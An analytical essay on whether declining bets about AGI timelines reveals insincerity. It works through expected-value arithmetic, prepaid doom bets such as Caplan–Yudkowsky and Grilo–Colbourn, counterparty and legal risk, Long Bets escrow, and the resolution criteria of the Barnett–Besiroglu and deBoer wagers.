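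Bryan Caplan, another economist at the same university, takes the strictest view. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, he calls betting "the gold standard of belief revelation" and says that a normal person who refuses to bet is being shifty. In *The Silence of the Bets*, also on Bet On It, he says he wants to separate people who measure their words from people who exaggerate and then claim that events have proved them right. On Econlib in 2020, when he had won 21 bets in a row, he argued that betting makes vague claims specific, persuades careless people to keep quiet, and builds records that show outsiders whom to trust.

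### The argument in five premises

Suppose that somebody with short timelines offers to bet that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and a sceptic who has called this very unlikely declines. The case against the sceptic is:

1. The probability that the sceptic states is below the implied probability on offer.
2. The loser will pay, in money worth having.
3. The bet settles on the thing in dispute.
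4. The sceptic can raise the stake without the bet turning bad.
5. The offer carries no information that should change the sceptic's mind.

Therefore, a sceptic who declines does not believe what they say.

Ana, the invented forecaster from earlier, gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance. Cleo, also invented, gives it 60% and offers Ana an even-money bet of $100. By their own estimates, Ana will gain 0.98 × $100 − 0.02 × $100 = $96 on average, and Cleo will gain 0.60 × $100 − 0.40 × $100 = $20. If Ana declines, she turns down a bet she apparently thinks is worth $96.

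Now suppose Ana privately agrees with Cleo and only says 2% because it makes her sound sensible. The same bet would then cost her $20 on average. Because the offer is attractive only to sincere sceptics, refusing it looks like an admission of insincerity.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if every premise is true, because Ana must also want the $96 more than she dislikes betting. She might think $96 in four years is not worth an argument about terms. This is why the fourth premise matters so much to people who make the challenge. At a stake of $10,000 her expected gain is $9,600, and few people would give that up to avoid arguing about terms. But a larger stake also makes it more important that the other premises are true, since a doubt about payment that hardly matters at $100 matters a great deal at $10,000.

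### What accepting and declining reveal

The economist Scott Sumner doesn't bet on his views, and he explained why on Econlib in December 2024. Before that year's US election he had written that Donald Trump had a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, which Trump did win. Betting markets, as Sumner remembered them, gave 25% to 30%. At 27.5 cents, the middle of that range, $100 would have bought about 364 tickets paying $1 each if Trump won the popular vote. By Sumner's estimate they were worth $182, an expected gain of $82, which is not far from Ana's $96. He didn't bet because he couldn't face working out how to open an account, and it would be odd to conclude from this that he hadn't believed his forecast.

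Refusals can still be evidence of insincerity even if one sincere person has refused. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, concedes several of the objections to the betting norm but argues that the chance of winning should often outweigh them, so that a refusal still gives observers some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose that 70% of sincere sceptics and 95% of insincere ones would decline a given bet. An observer who starts out undecided about a sceptic's sincerity should, after a refusal, think the chance of insincerity is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. After an acceptance, the chance of sincerity is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The 70% and 95% are guesses, but a refusal is weak evidence as long as most people decline most bets for ordinary reasons.

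Accepting a bet can also mislead others about what a person believes. The economics blogger Noah Smith once made bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot for taking the other side. According to Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. A person might also bet for insurance. A translator who thinks AGI is unlikely could reasonably bet a little on it at long odds, because the winnings would arrive just when the job disappeared. Tabarrok accepts in principle that people can bet for insurance but thinks it is unusual, since most bets between individuals concern things that aren't traded elsewhere.

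Accepting a bet can reveal little about a person's beliefs, as the best-known bet about dangerous AI shows. In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 2030. Under the announcement of the bet, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 and wanted to use Caplan's habit of winning to help the world survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Caplan's writing makes plain that he thought doom by 2030 was very unlikely, but the bet alone would not show this.

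### Declining any bet and declining a large one

Sumner has separate reasons for refusing small and large bets. A small win wouldn't change his life, and he would feel bad for a friend who lost. If he bet with one stranger, hostile readers would demand more bets, some too vague to settle, and taunt him if he refused. He would have to consult his wife about a large bet, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars. He is also more averse to risk than he was when younger.

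Hanson gave the standard reply to people who avoid all bets. He could not imagine that even very cautious people were unable to risk $10 a year, which would be enough to build a record of who tends to be right. He thought anyone who fears the record itself should perhaps be less opinionated. This is a good answer to people who say they are too poor or too afraid of risk to bet. It is a weaker answer to Sumner, who objects to the trouble of betting, because a $10 bet is as much trouble as a $1,000 one.

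People who take small bets and refuse large ones are in a much stronger position. If Ana accepts Cleo's $100 bet and declines one for $100,000, she has done what de Finetti's theory requires. Her refusal of the larger bet mostly reflects how much she can afford to lose and how far she trusts Cleo to pay. Caplan admits that stakes tend to stay low, and in Econlib (2010) he mentions spouses' disapproval as one reason.

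Critics can then complain that the small bets prove nothing. A reader of Econlib (2016) asked whether all of Caplan's outstanding bets together came to even $1,000, and called such sums a pittance next to his salary. But if a $100 bet is too small to show that someone is sincere, critics can't also treat that person's refusal of one as strong evidence of insincerity.

### Betting for an audience

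Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, thinks that people make small public bets mostly out of pride, much as they support a sports team. The arithmetic is consistent with this when stakes are low. If Ana privately agreed with Cleo, she would lose $20 on average by taking the $100 bet. Looking like a sceptic who stands by her views could easily be worth more than $20 to her, in which case she would accept whether or not she was sincere. On a $10,000 bet she would lose $2,000 on average, so she would have to value that appearance very highly to accept insincerely.

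Tabarrok replies that small bets do change what people say, whatever their motives, because the two sides have to agree on exact terms. That is a good reason to negotiate a bet, but it is a different benefit from finding out what someone believes. Two people can get most of the benefit of exact terms by writing them down without staking any money.

Reputation also distorts who bets against whom. Sumner agreed with Caplan on nearly all of Caplan's bets, but thought that many of Caplan's opponents had taken foolish positions. A reader of the Yudkowsky announcement observed that anyone could win ten bets by finding ten economists who expected hyperinflation. A record of wins is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the odds and the opponents, and a sceptic who has never bet may forecast better than someone who has won 21 times.

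The rule may also make people more timid. Cowen feared that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas, and Dourado suspects that it would push people into repeating conventional views to avoid being challenged. Hanson would expect a bet only from people who insist that something is true, not from those who offer an idea to think about. Caplan makes much the same distinction in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, where he says the burden falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when they hear good criticism. By that standard, a sceptic who calls short timelines absurd can be expected to bet, but one who only doubts that AGI is close cannot.

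Hanson's original proposal also contains a partial remedy for showing off. Traders would commit in advance to a date on which their bets would become public, and only those bets would count towards their reputation. This would stop them from hiding their losses or winning praise at the time of the bet.

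## Whether the winner gets paid

The case against sceptics who decline large bets depends on the loser paying and on the money being worth having. Sceptics often doubt that the other side would pay, while people with short timelines worry that their winnings would arrive too late to be useful.

In 2020 Kokotajlo asked readers of the forum LessWrong how he could usefully bet on his timelines. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turned out, would come by 2030. Money mattered to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out later was worth roughly nothing, whatever the odds.

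A milder version of this worry only changes the odds. Suppose Cleo, who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, expects a dollar to be half as useful to her after AGI as before it. Her even-money $100 bet with Ana is worth 0.60 × $50 − 0.40 × $100 = −$10 to her, so she should ask Ana to stake at least $133 against her $100. Ana, who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, would happily agree. But if Cleo expects the money to be useless after AGI, no stake from Ana is large enough to make an ordinary bet worthwhile for her.

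### The sceptic as lender

The usual way round this is a *prepaid bet*, in which the sceptic pays at the start and the other side returns the money with a premium if the predicted event doesn't happen. In a version Yudkowsky described in 2007, someone who doubts a predicted apocalypse pays X dollars every year until the predicted date. If the apocalypse hasn't happened by then, the other person starts paying back 2X dollars a year.

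In their 2017 bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front in return for a single payment of $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. If Caplan died, his heirs could collect, and if Yudkowsky died, his heir would owe the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Another reader reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligence with goals of its own and the world survives.

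Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms until April 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, who will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Colbourn had made a similar but much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor to charities.

Each of the three loans doubles the lender's money if the borrower pays, but over very different periods. Doubling over the 13 years of the 2017 bet is a return of 5.5% a year, the figure Caplan mentioned, while doubling in 3.7 years is a return of 2^(1/3.7) − 1, or about 21% a year.

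Suppose Caplan could safely earn 2% a year after inflation elsewhere. His $250 would grow to about $269 by 2030. The bet would pay $500, so it breaks even if the chance of payment is 269 ÷ 500, or 54%. He can accept up to a 46% chance of getting nothing.

| Prepaid bet | Paid at the start | Due, before inflation | Years | Yearly return | Break-even chance of non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
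| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |

The assumed 2% return matters most for the longest bet. If Caplan would otherwise have bought shares returning 5% a year, his break-even chance of non-payment was about 6% in 2017, compared with 40% in 2026.

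These percentages cover every reason for non-payment, including the end of the world. Someone who thinks the world has a 2% chance of ending by 2030 can tolerate a 45% chance that Colbourn defaults if it survives, and someone who puts the chance at 20% can tolerate 33%. So a person who thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everybody by 2030 could sensibly take Caplan's side, if they trusted Colbourn to pay.

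### Ten thousand euros on surviving 2027

Grilo had sent 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, and then came to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He looked for a worried person to bet with, so that he would have more to give. The terms appear in Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024):

- Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI in the spring of 2024.
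- If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, raised in line with US consumer prices since April 2024.
- Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He prefers an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax.
- If he can't decide, for example because he has died, the money goes to the organisation he named last. When he wrote, that was The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

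Grilo's alternative was a fund of global shares, which he assumed would return 5% a year after inflation, multiplying his money by 1.20 over 3.67 years. The bet would double it, so he needed to expect at least 1.20 ÷ 2, or 60%, of the payment. From what he knew of Colbourn he expected 90%, and he calculated a gain of 0.9 × €20,000 − €10,000 = €8,000. Subtracting the roughly €2,000 the shares would have earned leaves a gain of about €6,000.

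Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, or about one in 2.7 million over the life of the bet. He thought nearly all the risk of not being paid in full came from the borrower, Colbourn, for which he allowed 10%.

Colbourn thought AGI was no more than five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Overall, he gave about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so by his own estimate he received €10,000 and would repay €10,000 on average. He also thought the money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much would do in 2028.

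Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum quickly objected. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn would do better to borrow 10,000 and repay about 15,000 four years later. The end of the world would cancel either debt, and otherwise the ordinary loan would be cheaper. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. At 15%, however, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €16,700 over the period, which is less than he owes Grilo even before adjusting for inflation.

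Stein-Perlman's argument applies to prepaid bets in general. A bettor needs to be paid in advance only if they expect money to be useless after the event, in which case they wouldn't mind owing a bank money then either. Someone who expects money to keep its value can make an ordinary bet and collect at the end. Kokotajlo had seen this in 2020. One answer to his question suggested that he take $100 immediately and return $1,000 in 2035. He said he had already made a bet like that, but that it was strictly worse than a cheap loan on which he might owe $130. He lacked people willing to work on the problem, so he proposed trading effort instead. Capable people with longer timelines would act for five years as if he were right, and afterwards he would act as if they were right.

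Caplan thinks that people worried about AI doom would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But lenders limit what people can borrow, as Colbourn found, and somebody who gives doom a 60% chance still has, by their own estimate, a 40% chance of having to live with the debts.

People take the worried side of a prepaid bet either because they can't borrow cheaply or because they want something besides the money. Colbourn wanted publicity for his concern, and said he would rather have bet against an opponent who dismissed it than against Grilo, who broadly shared his values. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to make losing bets for publicity and present them as plain statements of belief. But the publicity also reassures the lender, because a borrower who has staked his public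 reputation has a reason to pay.

### Trust and the size of the loan

*Counterparty risk* is the risk that the loser of a bet doesn't pay. Colbourn said he preferred to offer his reputation as security, since he valued it more highly than the sums at stake. This security weakens as the loan grows. If a borrower values his reputation at $50,000, defaulting on $500 or €20,000 would be foolish. But if he owes $500,000, he gains $450,000 by not paying, and the lender has to rely on his conscience.

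Colbourn offered to go as high as $250,000. The table compares that with Caplan's actual loan, using the same terms and the same 2% alternative. The chances of default are invented.

| Loan | Due | Chance of default | Average repayment | Safe alternative | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $500 | 10% | $450 | $269 | $181 |
| $250,000 | $500,000 | 50% | $250,000 | $269,000 | −$19,000 |

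A sceptic certain that the world would survive could therefore accept the first loan and refuse the second. The lender can't easily fix this by asking for a bigger premium, because that also gives the borrower more to gain from defaulting.

A large repayment also requires savings, and a person who expects the world to end or change beyond recognition has less reason to save. One forum commenter argued that if you think the world is almost certainly doomed and extra money could help prevent that, it seems crazy not to spend the money and deal with your reputation later. Colbourn rejected this. He put the chance of doom at about 60%, planned to hold roughly half of his investments for the long term, and could sell a rental house if necessary. He also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double, but that gives a lender less reassurance.

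His answer works because he thought there was a good chance of survival. A borrower who put that chance at 5% would have little reason to save money for repayment, so the people whose forecasts a sceptic finds most absurd are also the riskiest to lend to.

The risk that the loser won't pay also changes with news about AI. A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to his view of AI, and expected Caplan to reassess that risk as evidence came in. Grilo answered a similar worry by saying that the risk from AI would look much the same in 2028, so Colbourn would be no more tempted to spend the money on reducing it. That reassures only people who share Grilo's forecast. If everyone is alive at the end of 2027 but AI looks far more dangerous, Grilo will have won the bet and Colbourn will have a much stronger motive not to pay.

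Some sceptics refuse to lend at all. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in 1,000. When asked on the Effective Altruism Forum to bet on this, Bouchard was willing to stake large sums if the bet paid out at the end, but couldn't see why anyone would take the other side. Bouchard declined the alternative, a seven-year loan to a stranger in another country with no way to compel repayment, calling it a cash gift.

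If the loan doubled in seven years, a lender who could safely earn 2% a year elsewhere would break even at a 43% chance of non-payment. Bouchard's chance of AGI accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of that. Refusing these terms is therefore almost no evidence of what Bouchard thinks about AGI. It implies that Bouchard sees at least a 43% chance that a stranger on the internet won't pay, which is not an absurd estimate.

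This excuse doesn't always apply, because some borrowers are known to the lender. Yudkowsky and Colbourn are both well known among people who argue about AI, and Caplan has lent to each. Another forum member suggested that a trusted person who knew both sides could vouch for them. A sceptic who wouldn't lend $250 to anyone, however well known, must have another reason for refusing.

### Collateral and the courts

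Before the bet with Grilo, Colbourn had advertised similar terms on X for nearly a year and found one taker, for about $30. After it, sceptical forum readers offered him bets ranging from $100 to six figures, but he reported that guaranteeing his payment to them was proving quite difficult.

One reader offered $1,000 to $10,000 if an asset such as a building secured the loan. Colbourn was willing to pledge his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that a court would not enforce the contract. Another forum member warned that a judge might treat the arrangement as an ordinary home loan, which could break rules on mortgage lending or excessive interest.

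Whether courts enforce private wagers depends on where the parties are. In Great Britain, since the *Gambling Act 2005* (2005), courts can enforce a gambling debt like any other debt. According to *Legality and Enforceability of Gambling Contracts*, the Act provides that a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement". The Gambling Commission can cancel bets it finds substantially unfair, but only those placed through licensed operators, so it cannot cancel a wager between two private people.

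A British court can still refuse to enforce a bet on the grounds that apply to any contract, such as mistake, illegality or a lack of intention. Lack of intention is probably the main risk for a bet between friends or on a forum, since a judge may conclude that the parties never meant the bet to be legally binding. Grilo and Colbourn wrote their full names under their terms and described the names as informal signatures.

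New York law is much less favourable to bettors. *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (New York State Senate, 2014) makes unlawful any wager that depends on an "unknown or contingent event", which plainly covers the arrival of AGI. *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* (Public.Law) makes contracts based on such wagers void, and *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-419* (Public.Law) lets people sue to recover a stake they have handed over, whether or not they lost the bet. On the face of these laws, a sceptic who prepaid $250,000 in New York could get the money back but could never collect the premium.

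North Carolina has nearly the same ban, and its General Assembly's *Gaming and betting contracts void* extends it to promises to repay money lent for betting. Virginia, where Caplan teaches, has a narrower rule. The Code of Virginia's *Gaming contracts void* covers money won or bet at a game, horse race, sport or pastime, and a bet on the end of the world does not easily fit any of these. Virginia's courts apply the rule strictly to actual games, and once refused to make a boys' club pay a bingo player her prize.

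The law hardly matters for small bets, since suing for $500 would usually cost more than $500. Someone lending a large sum would want to know in advance which country's courts would hear the case, and many American sceptics would find that their own courts would not help them collect.

In March 2025 another forum member tried to avoid the problem by using separate gifts instead of a wager. This donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. The donor published the legal template but did not promise that a court would enforce it. The return is again about 21% a year. Splitting the repayment seems to be an improvement, because the lender finds out halfway through whether the borrower pays, and has less money at risk for the second half.

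### Escrow and bets for charity

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the bet settles. This suits an ordinary bet but defeats most of the purpose of a prepaid one. Colbourn would have had to lock up €20,000 for Grilo in order to receive €10,000. One reader pointed out that he would do better to give €10,000 of his own to PauseAI. Colbourn partly answered this by saying that he meant to keep about half of his assets for the long term anyway, so he would lose little by locking some of them up. But he preferred to hold cryptocurrency, and a contract that releases coins automatically has to hold far more than the debt in case their price collapses.

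The Long Now Foundation's website Long Bets holds stakes in escrow for people who are willing to give their winnings to charity. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) summarises the rules. Both sides put up the same amount, at least $200 each, and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half of the investment income. The foundation keeps the other half, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, and charges a $50 fee. In the site's first bet, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules of that bet. Long Bets can also handle large sums, such as the investor Warren Buffett's bet on index funds against hedge funds, the subject of *The Million Dollar Long Bet*.

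The foundation's share grows with the length of the bet. *Long Term Bets* calculates that the share is 41% of the money on an even 30-year bet, assuming 2% inflation and a 4% real return. On the same assumptions, it is about 17% on a seven-year bet.

A confident sceptic should still like these terms. If two people stake $1,000 each for seven years and the fund grows by 6% a year, the winner's charity receives about $2,500, while $1,000 invested alone would have grown to about $1,500. Ignoring the $50 fee, either side comes out ahead on average if its chance of winning is above 60%. Bouchard claims a chance of over 99.9%, but considers Long Bets largely symbolic because everything goes to charity and both stakes are tied up for years. That is a fair complaint from someone who wants to make money, but a weaker one from someone who wants to show that they mean what they say, because the foundation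 already holds the money and so neither side can default.

The terms are harder for people with short timelines. Because the stakes must be equal, they would need to give AGI more than a 60% chance of arriving within the seven years. They would also have to care what a charity can do with the money after AGI has arrived, so Kokotajlo's objection applies to them in full.

The best-known attempt to use Long Bets for a large AGI bet failed because Elon Musk never replied. Musk had said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and in 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet against him. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the offer (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet next to Kurzweil's.

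## Whether the bet settles on the thing in dispute

Even when both stakes are in escrow, someone has to decide who won. The written conditions for deciding this are the bet's *resolution criteria*, and "AGI has arrived" is a poor criterion. Applying LEAP's test would mean comparing a system with professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which nobody will do to settle a $1,000 bet. LEAP will let its panel vote on the question, but two bettors who disagree about AI may also disagree about whose votes should count.

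Bettors usually choose a *proxy*, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one they disagree about. It might be a benchmark score, an unemployment rate, or the jump in output per person that decides the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). A proxy can make the wrong side win. If AI reaches the target while AGI is still decades away, the sceptic has to pay despite being right about AGI. The other side can lose in the same way if AGI arrives but the target isn't met.

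Ana, who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, expected to gain $96 from Cleo's even-money $100 bet. Suppose they settle it on a benchmark score instead. Ana thinks AI would reach that score 90% of the time if AGI comes by 2030, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Her chance of losing is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4, or 41%, and her expected gain drops to $18. If she raised the 40% to 50%, she would expect to lose about $2 and should decline, even though she would still give AGI by 2030 a 2% chance.

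### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would bet at even odds that at most one of seven named events would happen by 1 January 2026. Alternatively, they would make the same bet with a deadline of 1 January 2030, staking $1 for every $3 they could win.

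Barnett later went through the list and found something wrong with nearly every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| More than 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing at random scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or one needing $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | The computing power used was doubling every six months, which would easily pass the target |
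| More than 90% on MATH, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| More than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass all of its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert had probably exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, without breakages | Still probably a sound prediction |
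| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

The bet used benchmarks because both camps could accept them. People who expect AI to improve itself explosively expect it to do well on tests first, but some expect almost no economic effect until the explosion. An economic measure would not have provided evidence about their view in time.

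Two readers accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet but still expected a profit, because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Taking the bet was therefore weak evidence about his timelines. The sceptics could also lose even if each of the seven events was unlikely. If each had a 25% chance, independently of the others, two or more would happen about 56% of the time.

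One reader objected that the offer didn't contradict the post, because someone who gives short timelines a 30% chance has no reason to take an even bet unless they think the milestones are much more likely than dangerous AI. Barnett replied that the milestones obviously were much more likely, since a system anywhere near AGI should find them easy. But the post's author, who had by then retracted it, thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely in the world the post described. In that world, AI becomes very good at software engineering while its understanding of the physical world hardly improves, so it could be dangerous without being able to drive a car or stack dishes.

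The sceptics' position weakened within months, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems, which he had known mainly from selected examples, and found many that ordinary mathematical software could solve. He also learned that the 6.9% score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but moved his median date for AGI by only a few years.

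In March 2023 a reader told Barnett that a planned £900 million British supercomputer would soon make him lose the bet. Barnett answered that the $1 billion had to be spent on a single training run, so buying the machine didn't count. He was right about the terms, but he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early, and he conceded on 16 March. Besiroglu conceded that December. The two bets cost $1,000 in total.

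The sceptics conceded so early that nobody had to rule on the seven milestones at the deadline. AI did win Olympiad gold in July 2025, but one milestone alone would not have lost them the bet. The others would have needed careful checking. The terms excluded any result from a model that had seen the test questions in training, and in 2024 readers disagreed about whether that had happened with MATH. Another reader had wanted to void the bet if the leading laboratories deliberately slowed down, and somebody later asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before releasing it counted as a slowdown. These doubts might have helped the sceptics on a technicality, but probably not enough. On Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, traders in the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version.

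A reader argued that the early concession should make Barnett accept the post's timeline of three to seven years. He declined, because his timeline depended on the definition of AGI. If AGI meant scoring very well on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and it was still that late partly because he thought regulation or war could delay the effects. Besiroglu moved less, and in 2025, more than a year after conceding, he was still arguing alongside Erdil that the full automation of remote work was decades away.

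Barnett changed his estimate on the larger question by 23 years, which suggests that the milestones were loosely related to it. He blamed himself for choosing them without extrapolating the trends or studying the tests, both of which he could have done before the bet. He also worried that people would treat a loss as proof that he was deeply wrong, although he had never been very confident of winning.

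### Seventeen conditions on the American economy

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks predictions about AI are wildly exaggerated, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped to write *AI 2027* and took fast AI progress seriously, didn't accept. Critics usually accuse sceptics of refusing to bet. DeBoer complained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that a bet had become the only way to make people take scepticism seriously.

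Freddie deBoer deliberately left AGI out of his proposed bet. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him explaining that AGI has no scientific definition, so people can keep moving the goalposts, while economic figures are more or less objective. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them, and these are the main ones.

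| Measure | What deBoer needs |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 68% or higher |
| Jobs in any one official occupational category | No loss of 50% or more |
| GDP after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Productivity growth | No more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
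| Jobs in professional and business services | No fall of more than 35% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | No fall of more than 45% |

The other limits concern inflation, profits, wages and inequality. Nearly all of the limits look very generous, but traders gave deBoer only about a 60% chance of winning. The economist Arnold Kling independently gave the same figure.

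Seventeen conditions can produce that result even if each is very likely to hold. If each has a 97% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. The conditions aren't actually independent, since a severe recession would break several at once. If all 17 always failed together, deBoer's chance of winning would be 97%, and if no two ever failed together, it would be 1 − 17 × 0.03, or 49%.

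Traders doubted some conditions more than others. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* prices each condition separately, and the lowest prices were 71% for the one on occupational categories and 78% for the one on productivity. If these two were independent, both would hold only 55% of the time. That is below the 60% price for all the conditions together, so traders probably expected the two to fail together, though the prices may come from different days.

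The condition on occupations was careless, as Kling and several traders noticed. US official statistics sort jobs into about two dozen major groups and roughly 800 narrow occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. Losing half of a major group in three years would be a catastrophe. But if each of 800 narrow occupations had a one-in-1,000 chance of halving in that time, for any reason, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did, and deBoer would lose the bet because of a single small occupation. Traders mentioned interpreters and translators as an obvious candidate.

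He could have protected himself by allowing one condition to fail, as Barnett and Besiroglu did. If each condition had a 97% chance of being met, and again assuming independence, this would have raised his chance of winning from 60% to 91%, and his expected gain on an even $5,000 bet from about $960 to about $4,090. Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) use a similar rule in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Their bet counts as a crash only if revenue falls sharply for at least two of three businesses: OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. They too found it hard to choose criteria that only a crash could trigger.

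DeBoer had tried to deal with accidents by setting wide limits instead. When readers said that unemployment would never reach 18%, he replied that it had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find thresholds that another catastrophe wouldn't break. But wide limits make a win less informative. GDP could grow by more than 10% a year for three years without breaking his GDP condition. Growth that fast would probably break his productivity limit first, because if output per hour rose by only 20%, people would have to work about 12% more hours for output to rise by 35%. Even so, he would win on unemployment if AI alone pushed it to 17%, and hardly anyone would call that economy normal.

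Alexander replied by proposing ten years instead of three, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of deBoer's interview with a technology talk show. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two hadn't agreed on a bet at the time of the interview.

The charge doesn't fit Alexander's own forecasts. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2034, that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It gives only a 25% chance that AI would then take less than three years to do half of those jobs. Multiplying the two 25% figures gives around a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of them by February 2029. AI could break one of deBoer's conditions while doing far fewer jobs than that, but an even bet favoured Alexander only if the chance of at least one breaking was above 50%, and traders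 put it at about 40%. It was reasonable to decline an even bet on those terms and to ask for a longer one.

DeBoer also had good reason to decline a ten-year bet on the same terms. If his conditions kept failing at the same rate, his chance of winning would fall from 60% to about 18%, even if AI caused none of the failures. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would by itself bring GDP close to his limit. A fair ten-year bet would have needed new thresholds, and perhaps fewer of them.

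### Letting a website decide

Bettors can borrow a question that somebody else has promised to settle instead of writing their own criteria. Grilo, who had already lent Colbourn €10,000, offered such a bet in January 2025 in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. It was an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on whether Metaculus would resolve its question about superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. Grilo would pay if it did, and the other side would pay him in January 2029 if the question was still open.

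To meet the question's very high standard, AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Grilo has no control over the ruling, which should reassure an opponent. People with short timelines like Metaculus for the same reason. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a safety researcher offered to stake $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and proposed a Metaculus question as the natural way to settle it.

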